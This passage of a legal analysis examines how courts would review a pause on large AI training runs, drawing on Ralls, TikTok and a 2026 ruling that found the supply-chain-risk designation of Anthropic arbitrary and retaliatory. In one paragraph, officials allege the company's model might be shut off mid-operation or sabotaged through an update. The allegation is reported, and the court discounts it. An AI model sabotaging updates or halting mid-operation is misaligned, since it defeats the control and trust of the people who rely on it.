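The government might say that its best evidence of danger is classified. IEEPA lets officials show such evidence to the judge without showing it to the company. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that due process entitled the company to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. The government's case is safer if it can win without relying on classified evidence. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court upheld the law on the public record, without considering the classified material the government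 had offered.

Judges usually defer to officials' predictions about national security, but they expect officials to act as if they believe those predictions. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk arbitrary and retaliatory. The government's entire explanation was a four-page memo that officials prepared one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Officials first warned that Anthropic might shut off its model during a military operation, but later dropped that argument and said it might sabotage an update. The day after they completed the designation, a senior official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

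Lin's reasoning would not bind a judge in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation. But a developer challenging an order to stop training would look for the same kind of evidence, such as emails showing that officials negotiated to buy early access to its model while calling it too dangerous to develop. Those emails could help the developer more than expert testimony would.

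Anthropic lost one claim that would matter against a presidential pause. It argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin ruled that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. A President has much more control over what agencies buy than over what private companies train, so a developer challenging a pause should do better with this claim. It would still need to explain in detail why each statute the President cited did not authorise the pause.

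The table compares challenges to four versions of a six-month ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The state version covers only chips inside the state.

| Source of the pause | Strongest claim | Likely first ruling | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | The ban violates the First Amendment | Judge refuses an injunction | Whether training counts as speech, and how much evidence of danger judges require |
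| FTC rule | The FTC has not proved that training is likely to injure consumers | Appeals court blocks the rule | Whether the FTC finds evidence of actual injuries |
| Presidential order | No statute or constitutional power authorises the ban | Judge stops officials from enforcing it against the developer that sued | Which statute the President cites, and whether it limits judicial review |
| State law | The ban burdens interstate commerce too heavily | Judge refuses an injunction | Whether Congress overrides the state law |
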